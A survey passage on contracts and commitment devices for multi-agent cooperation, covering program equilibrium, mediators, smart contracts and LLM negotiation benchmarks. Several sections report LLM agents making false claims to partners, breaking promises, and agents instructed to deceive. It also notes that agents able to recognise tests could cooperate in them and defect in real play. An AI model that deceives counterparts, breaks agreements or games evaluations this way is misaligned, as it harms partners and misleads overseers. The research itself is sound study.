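A contract in this model is a rule θ that assigns a set of transfers to each state s and each combination of actions a. If agent i would normally earn rᵢ(s, a), it earns

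rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a)

under the contract. The transfers add up to zero across the agents, so the contract neither creates nor destroys reward. An "augmented" game adds a negotiation before the first step:

1. One agent proposes a contract from a given set.
2. The other agents accept or refuse it, all at the same time.
3. If all accept, the transfers apply automatically from then on. If anyone refuses, the agents play the original game.

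The main theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the augmented game is socially optimal, meaning it achieves the highest possible total reward. This holds if the set of possible contracts is rich enough and the agents can observe the whole game.

For the proof, let wᵢ be what agent i expects if the contract fails, and let W* be the highest total reward that any joint plan can achieve. The proposer can write a contract that specifies a plan achieving W* and charges any agent that departs from the plan more than that agent could gain by departing. Everyone then follows the plan. The contract can also include transfers that leave each responder with slightly more than its wᵢ, so each responder accepts. The proposer keeps the rest, which is almost W* minus the sum of the responders' wᵢ.

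Now suppose an equilibrium had a total below W*. No responder would accept less than its wᵢ, so the proposer would get less than it could from this contract. The proposer would therefore gain by proposing this contract instead, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The proof also shows that the proposer captures almost all the gain from cooperation. In the base game, A can propose that B pay it 0.99 when both cooperate. A then ends with 2.99 and B with 1.01, barely more than the 1 B would get by refusing. This contract needs heavier penalties than the equal one. B would gain 1 by defecting alone and would also avoid paying the 0.99, so the penalty for defecting alone must be nearly 2.

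### Whether the theorem excludes mutual refusal

With two agents, it does. Only one agent responds to the proposal, so its answer always decides whether the contract takes effect.

With three or more agents, the proof has a gap. It treats each responder's answer as decisive, but the responders answer at the same time and the contract needs all of them to accept. If two responders both refuse every proposal, neither can change the result by accepting alone. Mutual refusal is therefore an equilibrium, as in the simple acceptance game, and it leaves the agents with whatever they would have got without contracts. Tewolde and colleagues similarly find that universal rejection remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium in CoopEval. The gap could be closed by having the responders answer one after another, or by assuming that each responder accepts any contract that would benefit it if the others accepted.

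In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) repeat the claim about all equilibria for fully observable games. They also show that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare, even when agents see only part of the state.

### Experiments with learning agents

These two papers also tested contracts on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which improve by trial and error. The experiments predate the recent work on LLM agents, and the agents did not negotiate in language. The tests included one-move games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, along with simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. In the pollution game, agents collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean, and each agent gains more by leaving the cleaning to others. In the shared-resource game,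 apples grow back more slowly where agents have picked too many.

Contracts are difficult to learn by trial and error. An agent can judge a contract only if it knows how everyone will behave under it, but the agents learn that behaviour only while the contract is in force. Early in training, a good contract may bring no benefit because the agents have not yet learned to respond to the payments. They may therefore learn to refuse it and never discover its benefits.

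The researchers' solution is a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). It first puts many randomly chosen contracts into force so that the agents learn how to act under them. The agents then learn which contracts to propose and accept, using what they have learned about the consequences. The name refers to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act well under many different weightings of its goals.

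Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracting with three alternatives: agents trained separately to maximise their own reward, a single controller trained to maximise the total, and "gifting", in which agents can give reward to others but cannot commit to doing so. They report, using plots of total reward, that agents with contracts learned socially optimal or nearly optimal behaviour where separately trained agents did not. Gifting is a useful comparison because it also allows transfers. A selfish agent has little reason to make a gift once its partner has acted, whereas a binding payment influences the partner's choice beforehand.

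The experiments were easier than the theorem suggests because the researchers decided in advance which conduct a contract would reward or charge for, such as cleaning the river or picking apples where few were left. The agents then negotiated the size of the payment. The results show that learning agents can find and accept a useful payment, but not that they could work out for themselves what the contract should cover.

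### What the payments require

In these simulations, a transfer subtracts a number from one agent's reward and adds the same number to another's. Outside a simulation, agents need money or some other good that both value, and they may not value it equally. Suppose the injured agent in the base game values a payment at half of what it costs the defector. The payment must then exceed 2 to make cooperation dominant. A payment between 1 and 2 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too.

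The enforcer must also learn what the agents did. Jackson and Wilkie assume that a court or other third party can observe every action. If the enforcer detects only a fraction q of lone defections, the payment, like a fine, must exceed 1/q, but a lone defector in the base game has only 3 to pay with. When q is below a third, no payment the defector can make will deter it. The theorem on Markov games avoids this problem by allowing very large transfers, but Yamada's limit on promises is more realistic.

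Even a payment the defector can afford is useless if the enforcer cannot collect it. Jackson and Wilkie mention a deposit with a third party as one way to back a promise. But in the base game each agent starts with 1 and needs it to do the favour, so neither can deposit 1.5 in advance. The enforcer therefore has to collect from what the defector gained by the breach before the defector spends it, moves it or shuts down.

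The injured agent may also have to pay for enforcement. Suppose claiming its 1.5 costs 1. It still makes the claim, so an agent still does worse by defecting against a cooperator, and mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium. But an agent that cooperates with a defector now nets only 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by defecting too, so mutual defection is an equilibrium again. Cooperation would be dominant only if the payment exceeded 2. If a claim costs more than 1.5, the injured agent does better not to make it, and a partner that knows this will defect as if there were no contract.

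## Enforced strategies: programs, mediators and smart contracts

With side payments, agents can still defect but must pay for it afterwards. An enforcer can instead carry out a strategy that each agent fixed in advance, such as cooperating only with a partner that has committed to cooperate. The agents then have no chance to breach, and nobody has to collect money from a party that may already have spent it. These strategies are difficult to write because each depends on the other, so they need a way to reach a decision without looping forever.

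### A program that cooperates with its own copy

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a version of one-shot games in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players cannot intervene. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma only compares two texts. If the partner's source code is identical to its own, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. Suppose B submits this program in the base game. A then has these options:

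| What A submits | A's action | B's action | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| A different program that cooperates with B's | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| A different program that defects against B's | Defect | Defect | 1 |

If either player submits this program, the other does best by submitting it too, so two copies form an equilibrium. Defection still dominates in the underlying game, where B's action is held fixed, but here A cannot change its program without changing what B's program does. Because A's choice of program directly causes B's program to cooperate or defect, this also avoids the dispute about whether two copies of one model should cooperate because their choices are correlated.

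Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If B submits a program that always defects, A can get no more than 1.

The program is also fragile. If A's developer adds a comment or renames a variable, the program works as before, but the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each agent gets 1. Agents from different companies would therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand and avoid updating it separately.

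### Proofs and simulations

A more robust program looks at what its partner will do instead of how its partner's code is written. One way is to search for a mathematical proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It works as follows:

1. It reads the partner's source code.
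2. It searches every proof up to a fixed length for one showing that the partner will cooperate with it.
3. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

No partner can exploit this program. It cooperates only after finding a proof, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, provided the limit on proof length is large enough. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, shows that this doesn't require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. The theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that the two copies cooperate. If P had a proof, each copy would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this from the source code, so by Löb's theorem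 it can also prove P, and both copies find that proof.

Rewording the code no longer matters, but no general procedure can work out what every possible program will do, as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. The proof search is finite but far too long to run in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues establish what the programs do by proving theorems about them.

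DupocBot may also fail to cooperate with a program that would have cooperated with it. For example, a program might cooperate with everyone except one named program, and use its own proof search to check for this exception. It will cooperate with DupocBot because that search fails. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove that the search fails, and it is an open question whether a short enough proof exists.

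The other approach is to simulate the partner's program. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this loop. With a small probability, say 10%, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the partner's program playing against it and copies the partner's action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after ten runs on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both programs cooperate.

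A partner that always defects gains little from the unconditional 10%. In the base game it gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 2 from cooperating. A program with a different probability or different wording still gets cooperation if it cooperates. The simulation has to be faithful, because a partner that can tell when it is being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

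Programmers have found it hard to use an opponent's source code well. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored it and played randomly.

### Enforcement in place of patience

In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved the commitment folk theorem. In their model, each player submits a device that chooses an action in response to the other player's device. They showed that if a pattern of play in a two-player game, possibly a random one, gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other can force on it, the players can reach those expected payoffs in an equilibrium of a one-shot commitment game.

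The proof uses the same idea as the folk theorem for repeated games. Each device plays its part in the target outcome if the other device is the expected one, and punishes the other player if it is not. The requirements differ considerably:

| | Repeated game | Commitment game |
|---|---|---|
| **Rounds** | Many, with no known last round | One |
| **Patience** | δ must be high enough | Not needed |
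| **What players or devices must see** | Past actions | The other player's commitment |
| **Who punishes** | The players, who must still want to when the time comes | The device, whatever its owner wants by then |

Enforcement therefore substitutes for patience, but it doesn't select a good equilibrium. Commitment devices can use a single random draw to produce the same unequal division as the repeated base game, 2.4 for A and 1.2 for B. Both devices cooperate with probability 0.6, and otherwise only B's cooperates. If either player submits anything else, the other's device defects. Automatic punishment also lets players use commitments as threats.

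The devices in this theorem recognise one another individually, so they have the same weakness as Tennenholtz's program. They punish a player that uses a new device, even if that device would have behaved identically.

### Mediators

A mediator makes conditional cooperation possible without either agent reading the other's code. It acts for the players who delegate to it, by a rule they know in advance, but cannot force anyone to delegate. Suppose the rule is to cooperate if all players delegate and otherwise to defect on behalf of those who did. In the base game, the agents then face these payoffs:

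| | B delegates | B cooperates itself | B defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates itself** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects itself** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never gives A a lower payoff than defecting, and it gives A 1 more if B delegates too. Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium and leads to mutual cooperation. Mutual defection without the mediator is also an equilibrium, because one agent gains nothing by delegating alone. As with the contract that both agents must accept, even a small chance that the partner will delegate is a reason to delegate.

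The mediator needs information only about which agents have delegated to it. It carries out their actions itself, so it does not need to detect breaches or collect fines. But the agents must be able to hand over control of their actions, and they must trust the mediator to follow its rule.

The all-or-nothing rule becomes harder to use as the group grows. Suppose each of three agents can give up 1 to give each of the other two 1.5. If all cooperate, each gains 2. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an agent that stays out gains nothing, so all have reason to join. But if one agent is offline or malfunctioning, the other two also gain nothing. A more lenient mediator could cooperate whenever at least two agents delegate. An agent that stayed out would then gain 3 instead of 2 and leave the others with 0.5 each, so one agent would prefer to stay out.

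### Smart contracts as reaction functions

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. Its owner can deposit money in it and fix in advance how the contract will use the money in response to others' choices. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) uses a simpler model of such commitments than programs that read each other. Each player submits a reaction function, which specifies an action for every combination of actions by the others. The base game has only four reaction functions: always cooperate, always defect, match the partner, or do the opposite.

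An outcome can occur only if it is consistent with all the commitments. If A and B both submit "match the partner", mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, but one-sided cooperation is not, because neither agent would be matching the other. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player judges a set of commitments by the consistent outcome they like best, and count the set as an equilibrium only if all players like the same outcome best.

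Mutual matching is the only pair of commitments that supports cooperation in the base game. If B always cooperated or did the opposite of A, A could commit to defecting and get 3. If B matches, the same commitment leaves A with 1. This result depends on the assumption about the preferred outcome, because software that settled on the other consistent outcome would make both agents defect. An actual contract would need a rule that selects mutual cooperation.

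With two players, reaction functions can support exactly those outcomes that give each player at least its maxmin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself by a fixed action. In the base game, these outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With four or more players, reaction functions can support any outcome in any game, however bad. The players' commitments can depend on each other in such a way that if one player changes its commitment, either the outcome stays the same or no outcome is consistent with the commitments. In the model, having no consistent outcome is worse than anything else, so no player gains by changing its commitment.

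Gudmundsson and Hougaard consider such constructions artificial and propose a refinement. A reaction function is safe if it never leaves its owner below its maxmin payoff, whatever the others do. Matching is safe in the base game, since it yields 2 against cooperation and 1 against defection. It is also safe in the stag hunt, where it removes Aumann's worry about promises, because an agent committed to hunting only if its partner hunts never hunts alone. The refinement excludes outcomes in which an agent gets less than it could guarantee itself, but it does not exclude mutual defection, because a reaction function that always defects is also safe.

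They also describe a practical use for larger groups. Each player deposits the most it is willing to invest in a public good and commits to matching the average investment of the others, rounded down. A coordinating contract collects the commitments, finds an outcome consistent with all of them, makes the investments and returns what is left. If everyone matches, they can all invest the maximum. If one player commits to investing nothing, the only consistent outcome is that nobody invests. This works because the contract holds the money the players promised to invest, but it could not by itself make an agent share a data set.

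### Agreements that both sides must confirm

Commitment devices let their owners threaten actions that they would never agree to take. *Negotiated Binding Agreements* (Gavan, 2025) studies negotiation without such threats. In each round, the players simultaneously announce the actions they would take. If all of them repeat their announcements in the next round, those actions become binding. Otherwise, the negotiation continues, possibly forever, and delay does not reduce the players' payoffs. The main restriction is that a player may announce only actions it would agree to at some point in the negotiation.

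For two players, Gavan works out exactly which agreements are possible. Each player has a worst agreement, which serves as its punishment for departing from the plan. Two conditions make this punishment credible:

- The punished player is already making its best reply to the other's action, so it cannot do better by holding out for a different action of its own.
- The other player does at least as well by imposing this punishment as it would in its own worst agreement.

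Any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player's worst agreement can become binding. In the base game, mutual defection is the worst agreement for both players, so the possible agreements are mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Rational agents can negotiate and then bind themselves to defect, even when delay does not reduce their payoffs. If each agent expects the other to keep announcing defection, neither gains by announcing cooperation, since the other will not confirm. Gavan finds that allowing side payments doesn't remove this problem, because neither player can make the other pay.

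The restriction on threats matters more when the players are unequal. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 10 minus their total output. Firm 1's unit cost is 4 and firm 2's is 2. With commitment devices, firm 1 could threaten to produce 8 units, which would lower the price to 2 and prevent firm 2 from making a profit. Firm 1 would lose 16 by carrying out the threat, so it would never agree to that output. The harshest punishment it would agree to is producing 4 units. Firm 2's best reply is then 2 units, the price is 4, firm 1 breaks even and firm 2 earns 4. Every negotiated agreement must therefore give firm 2 at least 4, whereas the commitment folk theorem allows agreements that leave it with nothing.

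### Conditional disclosure of private information

These results assume that the players know one another's payoffs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends commitment games to players with private information. In its example, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers a split, and country 2 either accepts it or goes to war.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A strong country 2 will therefore only accept an offer of at least 0.7, and a weak one will accept 0.2 or more. If country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong, it expects a payoff of 0.66 from offering 0.2 and only 0.3 from offering 0.7. It therefore makes the low offer, and country 2 goes to war if its army is strong.

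Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. If country 2 is strong, it may therefore refuse inspection and fight, although both sides would prefer a settlement.

A conditional device solves this by admitting inspectors only if country 1's device commits to making a fair offer and leaving the weak point alone. With an offer of 0.75, a strong country 2 gets more than the 0.7 it expects from war, and country 1 keeps 0.25 instead of 0.1.

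DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players using such devices can reach any feasible payoffs, including efficient ones, that leave each player at least as well off as under the worst punishment the others could impose without revealing their private information to that player. If one player submits an unexpected device, the others share their private information with each other but not with that player, and punish it.

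The theorem requires disclosures that nobody can fake. An agent may hide its information, but it cannot, for example, pass off a weak army as a strong one. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their model as an upper limit on cooperation and say that current systems lack the abilities it assumes. They also extend Oesterheld's simulation method to private information, so that agents can cooperate without having to recognise an exact device.

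### Equilibria among fixed programs

Duclaux and colleagues examined which equilibria arise when players can choose among eight programs, including DupocBot, tit-for-tat, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. These are short programs that the researchers selected, and no LLM agents played. Mutual cooperation paid 2 each, mutual defection paid 0 each, and a lone defector got 3 while its partner lost 1. The equilibria fell into three groups:

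| Probability of mutual cooperation | Payoff per player | Normalised welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 11/18 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle group, each player chooses the unconditional cooperator half the time and otherwise picks one of two conditional programs. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players always choose it with a probability of at least 1/9 in these equilibria.

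The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. With the library of eight programs, every population ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5% did. Two of the match-ups depend on the open question about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, the share for the eight programs was 95.9%. Evolution may therefore help select among equilibria that theory alone can't separate, but the result depends on which programs the researchers put in the library.

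Full access to a partner's code is unusual, so Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much information each program had about its partner. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that a signal removes. A program cooperated if, given the signal, its partner was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with under full transparency. When the required probability was 0.8, all equilibria ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs with a lower required probability needed less transparency. At a required probability of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about the text of the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

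Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what its partner observes, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. Testing an agent on sample cases has this weakness if the agent can recognise the tests, because it can then cooperate in them and defect in the real game.

### LLM agents that read and write strategies

LLM agents could make program games more practical, since they can read code without needing a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this ability on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Models read each strategy's code and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The highest accuracy was 88.0%, by o4-mini on code without comments or informative class names. When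 the researchers replaced nearly all names with meaningless strings, o4-mini's accuracy fell only to 84.2%. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

Agents can sustain cooperation even if they sometimes misread each other's programs. Suppose both agents in the base game cooperate when they judge the other's program to be conditionally cooperative, and each judgement is wrong with probability e. Each agent's expected payoff is 2 − e. An agent that switched to constant defection would expect 1 + 2e, because its partner would mistakenly cooperate with probability e. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff as long as e is below one third. The benchmark's error rate of 12% is well below that limit, but its strategies were not written to deceive a reader, and predicting a reply to constant cooperation is easier than predicting a reply to one's own code.

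In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the open model Kimi-K2 write programs that played games against each other. They gave each agent one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so with deception where useful. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a program that played ten rounds and could read the partner's current code. Before writing, the agents could study their partner's previous program and past results. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing, with two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is in the partner's colour.

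The agents clearly reacted to one another. After the first stage, GPT-4o, acting as judge, found no link to the partner's previous program in only 9.9% of cases. But the programs soon made less use of the partner's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and moved towards variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to past actions. All three types of agent generally earned most when paired with the type that avoided exploitation, which lost some payoff to the other two, but not much.

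The spread of the three types was also simulated, with higher payoffs making a type more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these results as approximate program equilibria. But the simulation compares only three sets of instructions, so another program might earn more. The games also lasted ten rounds, and the agents met ten times, so ordinary reciprocity can explain much of the cooperation, as the drift towards tit-for-tat suggests. The experiment shows that LLM agents can write and revise conditional strategies, but gives little evidence that they can secure cooperation in a single round by reading code.

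In Glass's game, a "dictator" either splits an endowment of 60 equally with a recipient or keeps all of it. Each player's strategy is a short document written in ordinary language instead of code. An LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each document is a binding commitment because the player cannot depart from it once the LLM has applied it.

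Each of nine strategies played against all nine, including itself, as both dictator and recipient. The strategy "Mirror", which shares only with recipients that would share with it, received a share from eight of the nine dictators. The strategy that always keeps everything received a share only from the one that always shares. Payoffs rose less than proportionally with money, so receiving one share made up for giving about five. A strategy therefore loses much less by sharing conditionally than by cooperating in the base game.

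The result bears on commitment mainly because the documents all differed. Tennenholtz's program would have defected against every one of them, but the judge could recognise a cooperative strategy in unfamiliar words. However, the judge can misread a strategy, and it has to settle cases that the documents leave open. When Mirror met a copy of itself, the judge chose sharing, although the text was also consistent with keeping. Two matching reaction functions likewise allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

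## Turning a negotiated agreement into enforced code

When agents bargain in ordinary language, an enforcer needs definite terms before it can act on their agreement. After the agents negotiate, a person or model extracts the terms, software puts them into a structured form, and each party accepts the result. The enforcer then monitors the parties' actions and makes the promised transfer or imposes a penalty. A mistake at an early step can cause the enforcer to carry out an agreement the parties never made.

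Wyse and colleagues tested LLM agents on the whole process in CT-Bench, where two agents spend coloured chips to cross a four-by-four board. The start and goal squares, in opposite corners, are green. Seven of the other squares are red and seven are blue. The agent called Red has 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue has 14 blue chips and 2 green ones. The shortest route takes six moves, so an agent that spends six chips finishes with 10 and scores 20 + 5 × 10 = 70.

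### One agreement from conversation to transfer

In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, neither agent could reach the goal alone. Red opened by offering a red chip for a square that was in fact blue, and Blue pointed out the mistake. Blue then claimed that it could finish alone by a longer route. This was false, but Red believed it and added a green chip to its offer. After Blue had corrected two more squares, they agreed on these terms, with rows and columns numbered from zero:

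| Square | Who moves there | Who pays | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | Red | Blue | Blue |
| (2,1) | Red | Blue | Blue |
| (3,2) | Red | Blue | Blue |
| (2,0) | Blue | Red | Red |
| (3,1) | Blue | Red | Red |
| (3,3), the goal | Blue | Red | Green |

If both agents follow the routes they described, each pays for three of its own moves and three of its partner's, and both score 70, the best possible joint result. The negotiation could easily have failed, because Blue twice threatened to go on alone, which would have left both agents with nothing.

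A language model acting as judge then extracts the terms from the conversation. In this conversation, several offers had been replaced by later ones, so the judge had to identify the final terms. If it copied a square from an earlier offer, the contract would still run but would pay for the wrong move.

The structured form lists a giver, a receiver and a colour for each square. It allows only one entry per square, so it could not have recorded an earlier offer in which Red named square (3,2) twice. It also cannot include conditions, such as a promise to pay for a move only if the partner has already paid for one.

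Both agents see the structured contract and must accept it before it takes effect. They can then catch the judge's errors, but only if they compare the contract carefully with what they agreed to. These two agents had misread the board several times in a few messages, so their approval is a useful but unreliable check.

Monitoring is easy in CT-Bench because the game software processes every move. When Blue moves to (2,0), the software takes the red chip required for that move from Red. Outside a game, an enforcer may be unable to check whether a promised service was provided.

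The last possible failure is that an agent doesn't have a chip it promised. A giver in this position scores 0, which discourages reckless promises but doesn't help the partner whose move fails. CT-Bench hardly tests this problem. Red's 14 red chips are enough for both agents to cross every red square once, so normally only the green chips can run short.

### Three contracts and an unenforced alternative

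Without a contract, the agents can still make Pay-for-Partner deals, which are non-binding promises to pay for each other's moves. An agent that withholds a promised chip keeps 5 points, but its stranded partner can lose its entire score. An agent is most tempted to do this when it no longer needs help. On some boards, both squares next to the goal have the same colour, so one agent controls its partner's access. Agents in that position broke their promises about 30% of the time.

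Wyse and colleagues compared these deals with three kinds of contract, which the agents negotiated before the first move in up to eight turns:

- A tile contract is the kind described above, which code carries out.
- A judged contract also covers particular squares, but it stays in ordinary language, and the judge decides at each move whether it applies.
- A points contract transfers up to 20 points from an agent that reaches the goal to its partner. Code enforces the payment, but promises to supply chips remain unenforced.

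Because tile contracts and judged contracts are both binding, comparing them tests how agents represent an agreement, not whether anything enforces it.

The tests used 20 independent boards, on which both agents could finish unaided, 20 mutually dependent boards, on which neither could, and 40 asymmetric boards, on which only Red could. Averaged over six models, the results were:

| Contract | Joint reward as a share of the maximum | Games in which both finished | Contracts agreed | Asymmetric boards on which both gained |
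|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | – | 0% |
| Tile contract | 0.89 | 79% | 80% | 6% |
| Judged contract | 0.75 | 57% | 87% | 9% |
| Points contract | 0.78 | 62% | 92% | 10% |

These shares overstate how much the agents cooperated, because agents that never interacted would already average 0.5 across this mix of boards. Above that baseline, the agents secured about 54% of the possible gain without a contract and 78% with a tile contract. On mutually dependent boards, both agents finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a tile contract, but only 46% with a judged contract.

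The improvement from 0.77 to 0.89 is not due only to enforcement, because the agents with contracts also had a conversation and the others did not. But agents with judged contracts had both a conversation and enforcement and did no better than agents with neither. Enforcing an agreement is evidently not enough if the agents then plan badly around it.

### Which models benefited

The averages hide large differences between models:

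| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Reward share, no contract | Reward share, tile contract | Reward share, judged contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

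Almost all the gain from tile contracts came from the three models that scored lowest without contracts. Judged contracts also raised these models' scores but lowered the other three models' scores. Scout broke more than half its promises and gained nothing from tile contracts, while GPT-4.1 broke far fewer and gained a good deal, so preventing breaches can't fully explain the gains. Negotiating over particular squares may also have helped some models work out which chips they needed.

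In another version of the game, agents could swap chips on the spot, which left less opportunity to take a benefit and then refuse to return it. Tile contracts raised the average reward share there only from 0.81 to 0.84, as we would expect if they are most useful when one agent has to keep its side of the deal before the other does.

Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on mutually dependent boards. When Qwen3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it broke 96 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With a tile contract, those averages rose to 65.2 and 48.5. Enforcement protected GPT-4.1, which usually kept its promises, and Qwen also earned more than it had by exploiting GPT-4.1.

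### Why judged contracts did badly

On mutually dependent boards, each agent needs two chips from the other, four in total. Both tile and judged contracts covered about 2.6 squares on average, so the agents usually had to make further Pay-for-Partner deals to finish. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4 with tile contracts, but proposed only 1.4 and accepted 0.7 with judged contracts. When models declined to trade, they cited their contract as a reason 94% of the time with a judged contract and 74% with a tile contract. Wyse and colleagues conclude that contracts in ordinary language led the models to rely too heavily on an incomplete agreement.

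The drop in trading supports this explanation, but it doesn't show why the wording would have that effect. A short list may make the missing squares easier to notice than a long conversation full of rejected offers does. Agents with tile contracts also reviewed and accepted a summary, a step that judged contracts lacked. Giving agents the same summary while a judge enforced the original conversation would help separate these explanations.

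Errors by the judge are a less likely cause. Of the 1,155 moves it approved, only three fell outside the agreement, and in each case it had confused a square with one nearby. This check did not include moves the judge wrongly refused, but these were probably uncommon, because agents used about as many covered squares with judged contracts as with tile contracts.

### How the agents divided the gains

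On asymmetric boards, tile contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68%, while Red's did not change significantly. Red can score 70 alone, so it gains nothing from a contract in which each agent covers one of the other's moves. About half of the tile contracts on these boards had these equal terms.

Red could have done better by crossing more blue squares and having Blue pay for those moves. If Blue pays for two of Red's moves and Red pays for one of Blue's, Red finishes with 75 instead of the 70 it would get alone, and Blue finishes with 65 instead of 0. To find such a deal, a model has to plan a new route and negotiate the contract for it at the same time, which Wyse and colleagues suggest was too difficult for these models.

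Points contracts make it easier for Red to use its stronger position. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one agent stood to receive any points. In one game, Red demanded 20 points for helping Blue and settled for 18, with nothing promised in return. If Red supplied the one chip Blue needed, Red would finish with 83 and Blue with 57. Red's position was stronger still when the agents could see each other's chips, routes and goals. GPT-4.1 as Red negotiated an average net payment of 12.9 points with that information and 5.1 without it.

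However, these payments did little to make agents keep their other promises. Supplying a chip costs 5 points, so a selfish agent should be willing to supply one if it is paid more than 5 points for its partner's success. But agents broke 30% of their Pay-for-Partner promises, compared with 32% without a contract. It is unclear from these averages whether the agents agreed on payments that were too small or failed to respond to adequate ones.

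The main results come from copies of the same model playing each other, and all six models are well behind the current frontier. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once with each type of contract. Five runs with GPT-4.1 gave the same ranking of the contracts, although the share of games with judged contracts in which both agents finished changed by 10 percentage points. The prompts also included instructions to be selfish and the best routes for both sides, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents that must discover what a deal is worth.

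### Agreements that need more than a list

Extracting the terms is fairly easy when they fit a known template. In ContractSim, the catering test, a manual check found that the parser had translated every final contract correctly. But many agreements need code that also specifies who may act, in what order, and what happens when a request fails.

Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, tested how well language models write such code. They started with 600 existing smart contracts and had a model describe each in about 140 words, as a client might. Other models then wrote new contracts from the descriptions. The researchers ran the same transactions through the old and new code and measured how often the results matched. On the 500 contracts in the main test, they compared writing the code in one attempt with asking a simulated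 client questions first:

| Method | Steps that matched | Contracts that passed every sampled test |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 53.9% | 2.6% |
| Questions first | 72.9% | 19.6% |

The model usually filled gaps in the description with common conventions. In one case, the description didn't say who could pause the contract, so the model let only an owner do it. The original contract let anyone pause it, and the new code matched the original on only 25% of steps. One answer from the client raised the match to 100%. Questions about permissions, failed requests and unusual rules were generally the most useful.

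Detailed instructions helped more than questions did. In a smaller experiment, a requirements document of about 1,700 words raised the share of matching steps to 91%, but only 59% of the contracts passed every sampled test. Even a small error rate per step can leave many contracts with at least one mistake, and nobody can correct a smart contract's code after deployment.

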